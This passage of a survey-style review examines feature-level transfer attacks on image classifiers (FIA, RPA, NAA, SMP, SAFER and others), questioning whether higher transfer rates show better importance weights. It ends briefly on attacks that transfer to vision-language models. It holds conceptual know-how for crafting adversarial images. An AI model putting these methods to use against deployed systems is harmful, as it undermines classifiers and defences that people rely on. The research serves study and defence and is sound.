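| Self-Mix | 60.8% |
| Both | 66.1% |

The two transformations work better together than either does alone, which fits the argument for covering both coarse and fine detail. But the first row is an attack on the output, so the gap between it and the other rows includes the effect of switching to a feature-level attack. FIA's pixel masks averaged 59.7% on the same seven victim models in the main comparison, almost the same as Self-Mix alone. Working with frequencies alone is therefore not much better than masking pixels, and the improvement over FIA comes mainly from combining the two transformations.

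Self-Mix disturbs low frequencies as well as high ones, and BlockMix introduces new edges and textures along with new objects, so neither transformation isolates one end of the spectrum. The ablation compares two broad kinds of disturbance and can't establish how important each frequency range is.

### The size and shape of patches

FIA masks single pixels, and RPA's square patches add variation in size. Yang and colleagues argue that size is only one kind of variation. Their patches also vary in shape. They follow colours in the photograph, so their edges tend to line up with the edges of objects.

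They build these patches with SLIC, a standard algorithm for dividing an image into small regions of similar colour. It starts from a set of patch centres, assigns each pixel to the patch closest in position and colour, moves each centre to the middle of its patch, and repeats these last two steps a few times. The parameter $d$ controls the size of the patches, and $c$ controls how much position counts relative to colour. A high $c$ produces compact patches, while a low $c$ lets them follow colour boundaries.

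As $c$ approaches infinity, colour stops affecting the patches and they become RPA's squares. Setting $d$ to zero turns them into FIA's single pixels. Yang and colleagues use these two cases to prove that, with a single layer throughout, FIA and RPA are special cases of SMP. The proof guarantees that SMP's best settings are at least as good as the older attacks, but not that any particular settings are better.

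*SMP-Attack* compares five ways of masking:

- single pixels, as in FIA
- square patches of several sizes, as in RPA
- irregular patches with varying $d$ and fixed $c$
- irregular patches with fixed $d$ and varying $c$
- irregular patches with both varying

Varying both worked best with VGG-16 and Inception-ResNet-v2 as surrogates, each tested on three victims. This supports the claim that patches of one kind give incomplete weights, at least for these models. But the patches are still small. The main settings for $d$ run from 1 to 5, and at 5 the algorithm searches a window only 11 pixels wide. Masks of that size can follow part of an ear's outline but rarely hide the whole ear, so the weights contain little information about the effect of hiding a large part of the object.

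With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the full attack averaged 86.8% and RPA averaged 83.9%. The figures were 95.7% and 93.0% with VGG-19, and 68.2% and 62.1% with Inception-v3. These differences include the effect of the extra layer, so the comparison of masks is better evidence about patches.

### A single direction in feature space

An attack can also treat one pattern of activity across the whole feature map as the important one. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Fusing Logits of Top-1 Decomposed Feature*, found such a pattern with singular value decomposition. They arrange a feature map as a matrix $X$, with a row for each channel and a column for each position, and write it as a sum of simpler matrices:

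$$X = s_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + s_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \dots$$

Each term has one value per channel (in $u_i$), one value per position (in $v_i$) and an overall strength $s_i$. The terms are ordered from strongest to weakest, so the first is the best single-term approximation to $X$. Earlier work found that the first term tends to pick out the foreground object, and that strong terms carry over well between different kinds of images.

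The attack passes both the full feature map and its first term through the rest of the surrogate, averages the two sets of class scores, and raises the usual loss on that average. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, this increased MI-FGSM's average success rate on five other models from 45.4% to 49.9%. The attack is also fast because it needs no separate importance weights. On 1,000 images, with the same image transformations added to both methods, it took 1,029 seconds and FIA took 7,081.

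A single term can't represent a pattern like the one in the 2 by 2 table. If those numbers were activations, the two strengths would be equal, so there would be no unique first term. It would be equally good to keep only the 4 in channel 1, keep only the 4 in channel 2, or replace every value with 2, which matches the averages.

The ablations show that the leading direction is useful as a supplement to the full feature map, but not as a replacement for it. When Weng and colleagues used only the first term's class scores, success was much lower than when they mixed those scores equally with the full map's. Adding more terms to the second branch didn't help. Success was highest with one term, declined with more than two and levelled off at around five, as the sum approached the original feature map.

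### Better estimates or more varied gradients

All these remedies could work by estimating importance more accurately. They could also work because gradients from more varied sources depend less on the surrogate's peculiarities, whether or not the resulting weights describe importance well. If variety alone is enough, it should also help attacks that don't use importance weights, and variations unrelated to the object should help about as much as related ones.

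There is some evidence that variety improves transfer. *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Examples Through Mixed Frequency Inputs* describes an attack that mixes high-frequency content from other images into the photograph while computing ordinary gradients. The attack transferred better than earlier ones based on image transformations, which the paper attributes to accumulated gradients that point in a steadier direction. An attack can thus benefit from high-frequency variation without scoring any features. *Improving the transferability of adversarial attacks via self-ensemble* uses importance weights, but it attributes poor transfer to a lack of randomness and disrupts the important features at random.

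The singular value results fit this explanation too. Averaging the class scores of the full feature map and its first term resembles attacking two related models. Adding more terms to the second branch makes it more like the first, which would explain why success fell. But success would also fall if the first term held the features that models share, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. Using the second term alone in place of the first would be more informative, because it would remove the supposedly important direction while keeping the branches different.

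SAFER offers some contrary evidence. Luo and colleagues combined SAFER and its rivals with three methods that transform the image during the attack, by randomly resizing and padding it, mixing in other images, or altering its spectrum. SAFER's lead over the best of FIA, RPA and NAA was 3.4 points without these methods and 3.9, 3.0 and 2.8 points with them. If FIA lacked only variety in its pixel gradients, the added transformations should have closed most of that gap. SAFER's weights therefore seem to contribute something extra, though this could still come from averaging them over more varied images.

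The results for NAT separate the explanations more clearly than those for the other attacks. With one attempt, each image comes from a single generator, so choosing a good channel can explain NAT's success but variety among generators can't. The further gains from 10 and 40 attempts do depend on variety. The comparison still needs a generator that attacks a randomly chosen channel, because attacking any single channel might work better than LTP's objective. If so, the choice of channel would matter less than it appears.

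For SMP, the comparison of five masks doesn't show whether the improvement comes from the object's outlines or from the variety of the masks, because the most successful setting is also the most varied. One could test this by masking each photograph with irregular patches computed from a different photograph, which would keep the variety but remove the connection to the object. If success dropped to the level achieved with square patches, the object's outlines would explain the improvement, and if it stayed the same, irregular masks would be enough.

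## Whether higher transfer shows that importance was estimated better

Papers on feature-level attacks often treat the success rate as a measure of how good the weights are. Zhang, Wu and colleagues call finding a proper measure of neuron importance the "key point" in designing such an attack. Wang, Ge and colleagues credit the gains of RPA and FMAA over FIA to better identification of regions that matter to models in general. The inference has three premises:

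1. The new attack differs from the old one only in its weights.
2. It transfers better.
3. Only more accurate weights could explain the difference.

Few published comparisons meet the first condition. RPA changes the patch size, the dimming and the number of copies together, FMAA attacks a different layer on Inception-v3, and P2FA replaces the whole optimisation. The cleanest cases are the comparison of raw with averaged gradients by Wang, Guo and colleagues, and the comparison of NAA with FIA, but the third premise is doubtful even in these.

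### Accurate about which model

Weights can be accurate for the surrogate but not for the victim. Suppose an attacker can lower two features, A and B, by a combined distance of 1, and moves them in proportion to their weights. The surrogate's class score falls by 4 for each unit of A and by 3 for each unit of B. The victim's score doesn't depend on A and falls by 5 for each unit of B.

| Weights for A and B | Fall in A and B | Fall in surrogate's score | Fall in victim's score |
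|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3), correct for the surrogate | (0.80, 0.60) | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| (1, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| (3, 4) | (0.60, 0.80) | 4.8 | 4.0 |

Here transfer improves as the weights describe the surrogate less accurately. Equal weights contain no information about either model, yet they transfer better than the surrogate's true weights because they spread the damage more evenly. Averaging over masked copies might help FIA in the same way.

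The claim that better transfer means better weights therefore has to be about the victim model. Testing it directly would require measuring what the victim relies on. Neurons in different architectures don't correspond, so the comparison would have to use image regions.

### Nine attacks on one surrogate

Wang, Ge and colleagues benchmarked the main feature-level attacks under one protocol, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Their published averages include the surrogate, which most of these attacks fool almost every time. Six of the nine averages below also differ from the mean of the individual success rates by more than rounding can explain. The largest gap is for FIA, whose published average is 38.6% although its 13 individual rates average 41.0%. The last three columns exclude the surrogate. All figures are in percent.

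| Attack | Published average | Recomputed average | All 12 victims | 7 undefended victims | 5 defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 38.3 | 38.3 | 33.1 | 34.3 | 31.5 |
| IR | 36.9 | 38.4 | 33.3 | 34.6 | 31.4 |
| FIA | 38.6 | 41.0 | 36.2 | 39.4 | 31.8 |
| NAA | 40.5 | 40.6 | 36.9 | 40.4 | 31.9 |
| FMAA | 48.6 | 49.8 | 45.8 | 52.5 | 36.4 |
| DANAA | 56.6 | 55.1 | 51.6 | 57.7 | 43.0 |
| RPA | 59.5 | 60.2 | 57.3 | 65.3 | 46.2 |
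| P2FA | 69.3 | 69.3 | 66.8 | 79.6 | 48.8 |
| BFA | 71.6 | 71.1 | 68.9 | 80.7 | 52.3 |

NAA and FIA differ mainly in their weights, and NAA leads by only 0.6 points. A success rate near 40% on one victim model, measured over 1,000 images, has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Averaging over 12 victims reduces that error only partly, because they are all tested on the same images. The benchmark therefore doesn't establish that NAA transfers better than FIA, let alone that its weights are more accurate.

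RPA provides the best evidence that weights matter. It uses FIA's loss with different weights and leads FIA by 21.1 points. The number of copies is unlikely to explain so large a gap, because both attacks gained little from extra copies in their original experiments. FMAA, which uses the most copies in its published form, also did worse than RPA. Changing the weights can clearly change transfer a lot, but this doesn't show whether RPA's weights measure importance better or just make the attack disturb a wider range of features.

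### Why FIA's lead shrank

FIA's lead over MI-FGSM is only 3.1 points in the benchmark, but it was often more than 30 in the original experiments, which used Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The lead is smaller partly because MI-FGSM did better in the benchmark. On VGG-16, its success rate rose from 38.6% in the original experiments to 57.9%, while FIA's barely changed (71.4% to 71.2%). The two VGG-16 models may have different weights, but ResNet-50, the benchmark's surrogate, is probably a better surrogate for VGG-16 than Inception-v3 is, which leaves FIA less room to improve on MI-FGSM.

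FIA's lead over MI-FGSM also depends on the choice of victims. It averages 9.5 points on the benchmark's three convolutional victims, 1.9 on the four transformers and 0.2 on the five defences. On two of the transformers, ViT and PiT, FIA did slightly worse than MI-FGSM. Wang, Guo and colleagues had tested only convolutional networks, several of them from the same family as their surrogate.

Neither of these explains all of the difference. *SMP-Attack* reports an average of 78.1% for FIA with a ResNet-50 surrogate against convolutional victims, some of them adversarially trained. FIA averaged only 59.1% on the benchmark's three undefended convolutional victims. Two ResNet-50s trained differently may be quite different surrogates. Wang, Ge and colleagues note that the newer ResNet weights in torchvision, a widely used software library, were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more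 robust, and they recommend that researchers use them.

The choice of attacked layer may be another cause. Wang, Guo and colleagues chose their layers by success rate, and a layer that works well for one surrogate may not work well for another. In the benchmark, NAA fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, only 84.7% of the time, compared with 98.0% for FIA, so NAA was probably not running at its best settings.

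The gains of later attacks vary just as much. In its own experiments, RPA improved on the best previous attack by an average of 2.9 points on ordinary convolutional victims, but in the benchmark it leads FIA by 25.9 points on undefended victims. If transfer measured how accurately an attack estimates importance, RPA's weights would be a little better than FIA's in one set of experiments and much better in the other. That is possible, but poorly chosen settings for FIA would produce the same result.

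### Strong attacks without importance weights

Masking, dimming and adding noise to a photograph are all forms of data augmentation, which can improve an attack without any importance weights. The benchmark includes several strong attacks of this kind. Most of them alter the image while computing ordinary pixel gradients, but DRA changes the surrogate instead:

| Attack | What it changes | 12 victims | DiffPure |
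|---|---|---|---|
| MaskBlock | Masks blocks of the image in turn and accumulates the gradients | 36.9 | 14.4 |
| SIM | Averages gradients over copies of the image scaled by different factors | 43.5 | 17.7 |
| GRA | Averages gradients over nearby images and damps changes of sign | 65.4 | 41.3 |
| DRA | Fine-tunes the surrogate before the attack | 85.8 | 75.3 |
| OPS | Applies random transformations and perturbations | 90.4 | 88.9 |

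MaskBlock does about as well as FIA (36.2%), which also masks the image but uses the gradients to weight neurons. SIM leads NAA by 6.7 points, although both average gradients over dimmed copies of the photograph. MaskBlock and SIM aren't exact controls, since MaskBlock hides blocks instead of scattered pixels and both compute new gradients at every step. But the results suggest that masking and dimming could account for most of what FIA and NAA gain over MI-FGSM.

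MIG, an attack that replaces pixel gradients with integrated gradients, averages 43.6%, almost the same as SIM. With a black reference image, a pixel's integrated gradient is its average gradient over dimmed copies of the image, multiplied by its brightness. Brightness is never negative, so multiplying by it doesn't reverse the direction in which the attack moves the pixel. The near tie suggests that the averaging matters more than the attribution.

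GRA beats every weighted attack in the benchmark except P2FA and BFA. DRA (Distribution Relevant Attack), which has the highest average of any attack in its category, fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients match the distribution of real images in each class. By default, the benchmark then runs MI-FGSM on this surrogate. MI-FGSM averages 33.1% with the ordinary ResNet-50. Changing the surrogate can therefore improve transfer more than any of the weighting schemes.

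Importance weights aren't necessary for good transfer, even among feature-level attacks. TAP, the 2018 attack that adds a distance between feature maps to the usual loss, has a published average of 47.9%, compared with 38.6% for FIA. The errors in the published averages are too small to explain that gap. TAP fooled VGG-16 more than 93% of the time, while FIA did so 71.2% of the time. ILPD, which mixes the features of the clean and altered images, averages 59.6% on the 12 victims, slightly more than RPA.

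Wang, Ge and colleagues warn that comparisons between categories can mislead, because an attacker can combine methods from different categories. For example, an attack could use both FIA's weights and SIM's scaled copies. The comparison still shows that augmentation and a different surrogate can produce gains at least as large as those that researchers attribute to more accurate weights, although it doesn't show that the weights are wrong.

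One controlled test would use the same masked copies twice, once to compute neuron weights and once to average the pixel gradients of the ordinary loss. Another would keep FIA's loss but shuffle the sizes of the weights among neurons whose weights have the same sign. If the attack transferred just as well with shuffled weights, its success would depend only on which neurons it raises and which it lowers, not on how important each one is.

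### Perturbation size, settings and baselines

An attack may also transfer better because it changes the image more. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) makes this point and considers several remedies, including comparing attacks at matching distances from the original image and letting each attack finish before pulling its image back to a fixed distance. Even under the benchmark's shared budget of 16, a perturbation that moves every pixel by 16 is about 1.4 times as large, in Euclidean distance, as one that moves half of them by 16 and leaves the rest unchanged. Since the benchmark reports only success rates, its results could partly reflect how much of the budget each attack uses.

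The result of a comparison can also depend on the attacks' settings. *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, the 2022 study of commercial cloud services, limits its conclusions about attack algorithms to the hyperparameters it used. For example, the Carlini-Wagner attack has a setting $\kappa$ for how confidently the surrogate must be wrong. The study set $\kappa$ to zero for a fair comparison with other attacks, but acknowledges that an attacker might do better with a large value. Equal settings can therefore put some attacks at a disadvantage, while tuning each attack separately favours whichever one its designers tuned most carefully.

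Weak baselines are a common problem. Wang, Ge and colleagues found that several newer gradient-based attacks did worse than VMI-FGSM, an older attack that stabilises its steps using gradients from nearby images. VMI-FGSM's published average is 52.7%, compared with 36.3% for AI-FGTM and 39.9% for AdaMSI-FGM. Several attacks that transform the input also failed to beat an older one called DEM. A paper that leaves out the strongest older attack can report a large gain even if its own method adds little. Wang, Ge and colleagues also recommend that researchers report how much computation an attack uses, because many attacks achieve their gains through extra gradient computations.

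*TransferBench* makes related criticisms of how earlier work evaluated attacks that use several surrogates and a few queries to the victim. It describes those evaluations as systematically biased because they ignored how the choice of surrogates affects transfer, how the attacks perform against robust victims and whether the queries are necessary. Feature-level attacks usually need no queries, but the other two criticisms also apply to them. A paper that tests FIA on one surrogate and a few related victims can't show whether high transfer comes from good weights or from a lucky pairing of models.

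### Results against defences

The weighted attacks look much weaker against DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and uses a generative model to remove the noise and the attacker's changes. FIA succeeded 12.1% of the time, less often than MI-FGSM (13.3%) or even one-step FGSM (15.8%). NAA reached 12.6%, FMAA 13.4%, DANAA 17.6%, P2FA 22.2%, RPA 23.6% and BFA 26.0%.

Success against DiffPure's cleaning seems to depend more on whether the perturbation is coarse or fine than on whether the attack targets the object's own features or fine, model-specific patterns. TIM, which blurs the pixel gradients before each step, reached 32.3%, and PI-FGSM, which passes excess changes on to surrounding pixels, reached 38.3%. Neither method estimates which features are important, but both beat BFA against DiffPure, even though BFA's average on the undefended victims is 42 points higher than PI-FGSM's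 and about 50 points higher than TIM's.

Results on the adversarially trained victim are even weaker evidence about the weights. The seven weighted attacks all scored between 40.3% and 45.0%, while I-FGSM scored 39.7%, and most of that is probably error on clean photographs. Scores differ far more against HGD, a defence that removes noise from the input. BFA reached 78.0%, P2FA 66.3%, RPA 58.3% and FIA only 19.2%. An average over the five defences therefore combines tests that measure different things.

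### Importance maps that change without the label

Importance scores can change a lot between two photographs that look the same and get the same label. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) designed perturbations to cause such changes in plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which all score each pixel. Their attack resembles I-FGSM, but it maximises a change in the importance map instead of the classification loss. One version reduces the importance of the pixels that originally scored highest, and another moves the map's centre of mass. The attack runs for up to 300 steps and, from the images that still get the original label, keeps the one whose map changed most.

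The experiments used SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, and 512 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. For all three methods, even randomly changing every pixel by 8 left, on average, fewer than 300 of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in the top 1,000. Because this random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact, much of the change in ranking probably occurred within small areas. The designed perturbations disrupted the maps much more, and integrated gradients was the most robust to them.

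To explain the fragility, Ghorbani and his co-authors use the same approximation that describes outdated weights, applied to pixels: a small perturbation $\delta$ changes the gradient by about $H\delta$. Their simplest non-linear example is a score $S = g(w \cdot x)$, where $g$ is a curved function. The relative change in the gradient for every pixel is then

$$\frac{(w \cdot \delta)\, g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)}$$

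If $\delta$ follows the signs of the weights, as in FGSM, $w \cdot \delta$ can grow with the number of pixels, so a small change to each pixel can cause a large change in the gradient.

However, this example doesn't explain why rankings change, because every pixel's gradient grows or shrinks by the same factor. Ghorbani et al. divide each map by its total before comparing maps, which removes that factor, so by their measure the importance scores in this model can't change. The ranking can change only if interactions affect some pixels' gradients more than others, which can happen in deeper networks.

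FIA's usual budget allows changes twice as large as those in that experiment, so its ranking of neurons may not hold by the end of the attack. But an unstable map isn't necessarily wrong. Ghorbani and colleagues stress that a gradient can correctly measure the network's sensitivity at both images, and that the difference between the two measurements comes from the network. Weights can also be stable without being accurate for the clean photograph. FIA's averaging may improve transfer because the weights remain usable over a wider range of images. The 2017 experiments scored pixels without regard to sign, so they don't show how much FIA's signed neuron weights change.

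In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) aim to expose weaknesses in the attribution method rather than in the network. They object that the usual tests of attributions largely ignore differences in the model's output. If a perturbation lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.95 to 0.55, the label stays the same, but a faithful importance map should probably change. They propose a stricter definition of similar inputs, a generative network to produce them, and a new measure of robustness.

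### Removing features to test importance

Deletion and insertion tests check importance scores more directly. In a deletion test, a researcher removes pixels from the highest-scoring to the lowest and records how the class score falls. In an insertion test, the researcher adds them back in the same order and records how the class score rises. If the ranking is good, the class score should fall quickly in the first test and rise quickly in the second.

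Researchers rely on these tests because photographs don't come with correct importance scores. As *Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution for Diverse Modalities and Models* (2024) explains, producing such scores would require the accurate interpretation that attribution methods are meant to provide. Its condition for faithful scores is that removing a higher-scoring feature should have at least as large an effect as removing a lower-scoring one. Because this condition covers features one at a time, a ranking can meet it and still give the wrong pair to remove if features interact.

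It is also hard to remove a feature without adding something else. A black patch, for example, has edges and a colour that the model may respond to. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) points out that accuracy may drop because important pixels are lost or because the damaged images look unlike the training data.

Retraining addresses the second problem. The researcher removes the highest-scoring pixels from both the training and test images, then trains a new model, so the damaged test images resemble the ones it learned from. But suppose the original model recognises dogs by their ears, and the researcher removes the ears from every photograph. The new model can learn to use the muzzle and remain accurate, which makes the ears seem unimportant. The test therefore measures whether another model can learn the task from the remaining pixels, not what the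 original model used. That measurement may be more relevant to transfer, since the victim is also another model.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) shows that retraining can also reward the wrong maps, because the shape of the removed area can reveal the label. If an importance map outlines a bird perfectly, removing the highest-scoring pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, and a new model can learn to recognise the hole. Accuracy then stays high, which makes an excellent map look poor. The paper's alternative, Remove and Debias (ROAD), reduces this leakage and needs no retraining, which cuts computation by up to 99%. With ROAD, different versions of the removal test also agree more about which attribution methods are best.

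*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* avoids removing features by using cases where their relative importance is known in advance. It tests the original model on images like those in its training data. A researcher could test FIA's weights similarly by pasting dogs into photographs of different places, then training one surrogate to name the breed and another to name the place. Neurons that respond to the dog should get larger weights in the first surrogate than in the second. If they didn't, high transfer would be a poor reason to call the weights accurate.

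No study appears to have used removal tests to compare the weights of FIA and its successors, and then checked whether the attacks whose weights do better on those tests also transfer better. Earlier measurements by Dhamdhere and colleagues give some reason to doubt a close link. The quantity NAA uses as weights predicted the effect of removing a filter much less well than gradient times activation did, yet NAA transfers about as well as FIA or better. But that experiment didn't test transfer, and removing a filter completely is a much larger change than an attack makes.

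*Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) works in the opposite direction, using transferable attacks to compute pixel attributions, which it then scores with insertion and deletion tests. It uses the GRA attack for ResNet-50, VGG-16 and the transformer MaxViT-T. It treats insertion as the main measure because a network's vulnerability to adversarial changes can make deletion results misleading. Even if stronger attacks always produced better attributions, better neuron weights wouldn't necessarily produce stronger attacks.

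A researcher could test this by computing several sets of weights for the same layer of one surrogate and running the same attack with each. For every photograph, the researcher would lower the activations of small groups of neurons, compare the actual change in the class score with the change the weights predict, and record whether the attack fools each victim model. This would provide thousands of comparisons instead of one for each attack. The researcher would also need to account for how often each photograph transfers under other attacks, since some photographs are easier to misclassify whatever the weights are.

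### Vision-language models

Attacks also transfer between vision-language models, which process images and text together. In their 2026 review, Wang, Ge and colleagues report that disrupting the match between image and text representations can fool unseen models of this kind. They attribute the transfer to a representation that images and text share. They also find that attacks that ignore interactions between the image and the text often transfer less well. The review gives no success rates for these models and doesn't compare importance weights, so it doesn't show whether better weights would improve transfer between these models.
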